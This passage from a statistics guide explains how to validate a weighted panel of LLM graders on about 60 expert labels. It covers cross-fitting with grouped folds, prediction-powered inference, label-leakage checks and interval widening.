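Cross-fitting rotates the roles instead. The team divides the labels into folds, fits on all but one, scores the fold it left out, and repeats until it has scored every fold. For a panel with a true accuracy of 90%, the designs compare like this:

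| Design | Labels for each fit | Labels for checking | Expert fails among them | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 48 | 12 | about 2 | 8.7 points |
| One split | 40 | 20 | 4 | 6.7 points |
| One split | 30 | 30 | 6 | 5.5 points |
| Five folds | 48 | 60 | 12 | at least 3.9 points |

The advantage of a single split is that it tests a specific panel, which the team can then use unchanged, and an ordinary confidence interval applies to the result. If the team can buy more labels later, the best final check is a fresh random batch used only once.

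### Five folds, step by step

With 60 labels, the procedure looks like this:

1. Put related answers into groups, then divide the groups into five folds of about 12 answers, with two or three expert fails in each.
2. Set one fold aside. Choose the prompt examples from the other 48 answers, and run every grader with those examples on all the remaining answers.
3. Calculate the weights from the 48 answers, leaving out the examples. Set any cut-off or penalty here too, if necessary by a smaller rotation within the 48.
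4. Mark the 12 held-out answers with the finished panel, and change nothing after seeing the result.
5. Start again from scratch with the next fold set aside, until every answer has one mark from a panel that never used its label.
6. Compare the 60 marks with the expert labels in a single table, and calculate sensitivity and specificity from the pooled counts.

Every decision that uses an expert label has to happen inside the fold, including less obvious ones such as dropping a grader that looks close to chance or deciding how far to shrink the weights. Suppose the team picks the best of 20 prompt versions on all 60 labels and then cross-fits only the weights. If all the versions are equally good and every pair disagrees on 10% of answers, the chosen prompt's score is about five percentage points too high, and averaging across the folds does not correct this. Work that uses no expert labels,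 such as searching all 5,000 answers for graders that are near-copies, can happen outside the fold.

Choosing new examples in every fold gives each grader five different prompts, so marking all 5,000 answers with five graders takes 125,000 grades instead of 25,000. If the team sets a few examples aside at the start and freezes the prompts, only the weights change between folds, and the team can reuse the existing grades.

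Related answers must share a fold even when none of them appears in a prompt. In the earlier case of five answers to each of 12 questions, suppose each grader marks all five answers to a question correctly or all five incorrectly, so the labels contain only 12 independent results. The best of five 80% graders will score about 92% on them. If the team assigns answers to folds at random, nearly every held-out answer will have another answer to the same question among the 48 used to choose the grader, and the winner will still score about 90% on the held-out answers. Keeping all the answers to a question in one fold brings the winner's average held-out score back to 80%.

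*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) tuned grader prompts on 250 labelled examples. It grouped the answers by instruction before splitting them, because its datasets had up to 100 answers to the same instruction.

### What the held-out score describes

The 60 marks come from five different panels. After the check, the team will normally fit a sixth panel on all 60 labels and use that one, which has not been tested on any held-out labels.

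The cross-fitted score therefore describes how well panels built this way from 48 labels do on average. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved a strong version of this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors. In that setting, for a given set of inputs, the cross-validation score is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, so a good score is no evidence that this particular fit turned out well.

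Suppose the procedure is to pick the best single grader. In 85% of possible samples it picks one that is right on 90% of answers, and in the rest it picks one that is right on 80%. The procedure's average accuracy is 88.5%, but the team will end up with a grader whose accuracy is either 90% or 80%. The average is the right figure for deciding whether to use the procedure. If an important decision depends on the final panel, the team needs fresh labels to test it. Fitting the final panel on 60 labels instead of 48 will usually make its accuracy slightly higher than the cross-fitted score, but this isn't guaranteed.

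*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for tuned prompts. Its method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly splits a separate pool of items, using one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the result. The guarantees require weights that change smoothly with the scores, so they don't directly cover a team that picks the highest-scoring candidate. At the setting used in the main experiments, a candidate that scores 90% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 80%, so the estimate is close to the shortlist's average, which could be well below the accuracy of the prompt the team deploys.

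### Cross-prediction

Cross-fitting can also protect the estimate of the failure rate. Fitting the panel on the same labels that later correct its total undermines prediction-powered inference (PPI), as does leaking labels into a prompt. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, call this "double dipping".

Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid it with folds. Their estimate is

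failure rate = average fail rate of the five panels on the unlabelled answers − average of (held-out panel's mark − expert's mark) on the labelled answers.

Suppose the five panels fail 20%, 21%, 22%, 23% and 24% of the unlabelled answers, an average of 22%. On the 60 labelled answers, the held-out panels fail 13 and the experts fail 12. Subtracting the difference of one in 60, or 1.7 points, from the average gives an estimate of 20.3%.

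One test compared cross-prediction with splitting the labels once and with using the labels alone. The task was to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared, using satellite images and 319 labelled sites. Cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either alternative, and they still contained the true value about as often as intended. Its intervals also varied less from one random sample to another. The standard deviation of the lower limit was 1.6 points, compared with 2.0 for a single split and just under 2.0 for the labels alone.

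The simulations are closer to the team's position, because the smallest used 100 labels. Cross-prediction was less stable than using the labels alone when the inputs were useless for predicting the outcome, about equally stable when they could explain half of the variation, and clearly more stable when they explained all of it. It was more stable than a single split in every case. These models were trained from scratch, which takes more labels than weighting five existing graders, but fitting still may not help with only 60 labels.

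Zrnic and Candès also tried fitting on all the labels without folds. In the rainforest data, the intervals were narrower but contained the true value less often than they should have. The problem faded as the number of labels grew.

*Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the cross-fitted estimate is exactly unbiased at any sample size, whatever algorithm does the fitting. Once a panel is fitted, the held-out answers and the unlabelled ones are still random samples from the same population. The panel's average mark therefore differs between them only by chance, and it cancels out on average. The folds don't have to be independent. If they differ in size, as grouped folds often will, each fold counts in proportion to its number of labels.

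The proof has conditions that a team could easily break:

- The labelled and unlabelled answers must be independent random samples, or the team must know the correct sampling weights.
- The fit can't use the unlabelled answers. A Dawid–Skene model fitted to the votes on those answers would violate this.
- The fit can't use labels from the held-out fold. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that their own stacking method does so when it sets its final weights, and so loses exact unbiasedness.

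Balancing the expert fails across folds also slightly violates the last condition, because the number of fails among the 48 labels then roughly determines the number in the other 12. The resulting bias should be small, and without balancing, a fold might have no fails.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If the held-out panels are wrong on four of the 60 answers, with two false passes and two false fails, the standard error is about 3.4 points, compared with 5.2 for the expert labels alone. The interval also relies on a large-sample approximation, which requires the fitted panels to stabilize as labels accumulate.

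Chernozhukov and colleagues tested the method on a trial that gave some low-income Americans $1,000 a month. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted each person's outcomes from a survey, and the researchers treated only 10% of the real outcomes as known, at most about 300 people. Using the predictions without fitting reduced the variance by 19.6% on average. The best stacked models, which also used survey answers and examples in the prompt, reduced it by 27.6%. The researchers excluded the people used as examples from the analysis. Stacking beat equal weights by 4.3 percentage points on average, but a single ridge regression came within 0.3 points of stacking. The team has a fifth as many labels, so fitting offers it a smaller potential benefit at a greater risk.

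### Intervals from dependent folds

The 60 held-out marks are not independent, because any two of the five panels share 36 of the 48 labels used to fit each one. Each label helps to fit four panels and checks the fifth, so one unusual answer can affect the marks in every other fold. The ordinary standard error does not account for this dependence.

In an example from Bates and colleagues, a model with 1,000 inputs learned from 90 data points. Ordinary 90% intervals missed the true error 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10% of the time. A panel with five heavily shrunk weights is much more stable than that model, so its intervals should need less widening. If the panel is right on 54 of 60 held-out answers, the ordinary interval for its accuracy is about 80% to 95%, and the team should treat that as the narrowest plausible range.

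No formula can estimate the missing uncertainty without bias from a single round of cross-validation. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which repeats the process on parts of the data to measure how far off its estimates are. As *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) points out, this takes many fits. With five folds, each random division of the data needs 15 different fits, so 200 divisions need 3,000. This is quick if the team only recalculates weights from stored grades, but slow if every fit needs a new prompt.

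Lee and Kim propose fitting only once and correcting the variance afterwards. For a regression with five weights and an intercept, the adjustment would divide the squared errors by 54 instead of 60, raising the standard error by about 5%. However, their proof covers only one kind of regression, and the adjustment counts only the fitted coefficients, not the prompts the team tried and abandoned.

### Checks before trusting a weighted panel

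The team should compare the weighted panel with an equal vote and with the best single grader, scoring all three on the same held-out answers. It should choose the best grader separately in each fold, using only the 48 labels used for fitting. Choosing that grader on all 60 labels inflates its score by up to six points. If the weighted panel beats an equal vote on the labels used for fitting but not on the held-out ones, its weights have been fitted to noise.

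Only the answers on which the weighted panel and the equal vote disagree can help show which is more accurate. If there are five such answers and the weighted panel is right on all of them, luck alone would produce that result about 3% of the time. With fewer than five, even a perfect record is weak evidence, and the team should keep the equal vote.

To see how much the weights vary with the choice of labels, the team recalculates them on about 1,000 bootstrap samples, drawing whole groups if the answers are related. With one right and one wrong mark added to each record, grader A's log-odds weight is 2.43, and the middle 95% of resamples run from about 1.8 to 3.4. Grader D's weight is 1.33, with a range of about 0.8 to 2.1. The ranges overlap even though A and D are the best and worst graders. If a weight changes sign across resamples, that is a reason to set it to zero. If two stacking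 weights move in opposite directions while their sum stays steady, the two graders are probably near-copies and should share one weight.

These resamples shouldn't be split into folds, because the same answer can appear twice in a resample and end up on both sides of the split.

A team can test for label leakage by shuffling the expert labels and rerunning everything. Shuffling leaves nothing to learn, so the held-out kappa should average about zero over many shuffles. If the team picks the best of five graders on all 60 labels instead of inside the folds, kappa will average about 0.15. If a prompt contains the expert's mark for the answer being graded, a grader that copies that mark will agree almost perfectly with the shuffled labels.

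Shuffling the expert labels individually can't reveal leakage between related answers, because it also removes the similarity between those answers' labels. To test for this leakage, the team has to move each question's labels as a block.

**Every test set should include both passes and fails.** A fold with no answers that the experts failed can't be used to measure sensitivity, and a panel that passes everything scores 100% on it. If the team assigns the 60 answers to folds at random, there is about a 24% chance that at least one of the five folds has no fails. At a failure rate of 5%, the whole calibration set has about three fails, so at least two folds will have none however the team arranges them. The team should print the score of a grader that always says "pass" next to every score. This would also reveal labels that are all the same, which appears to be the problem with Li's recalibration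 results.
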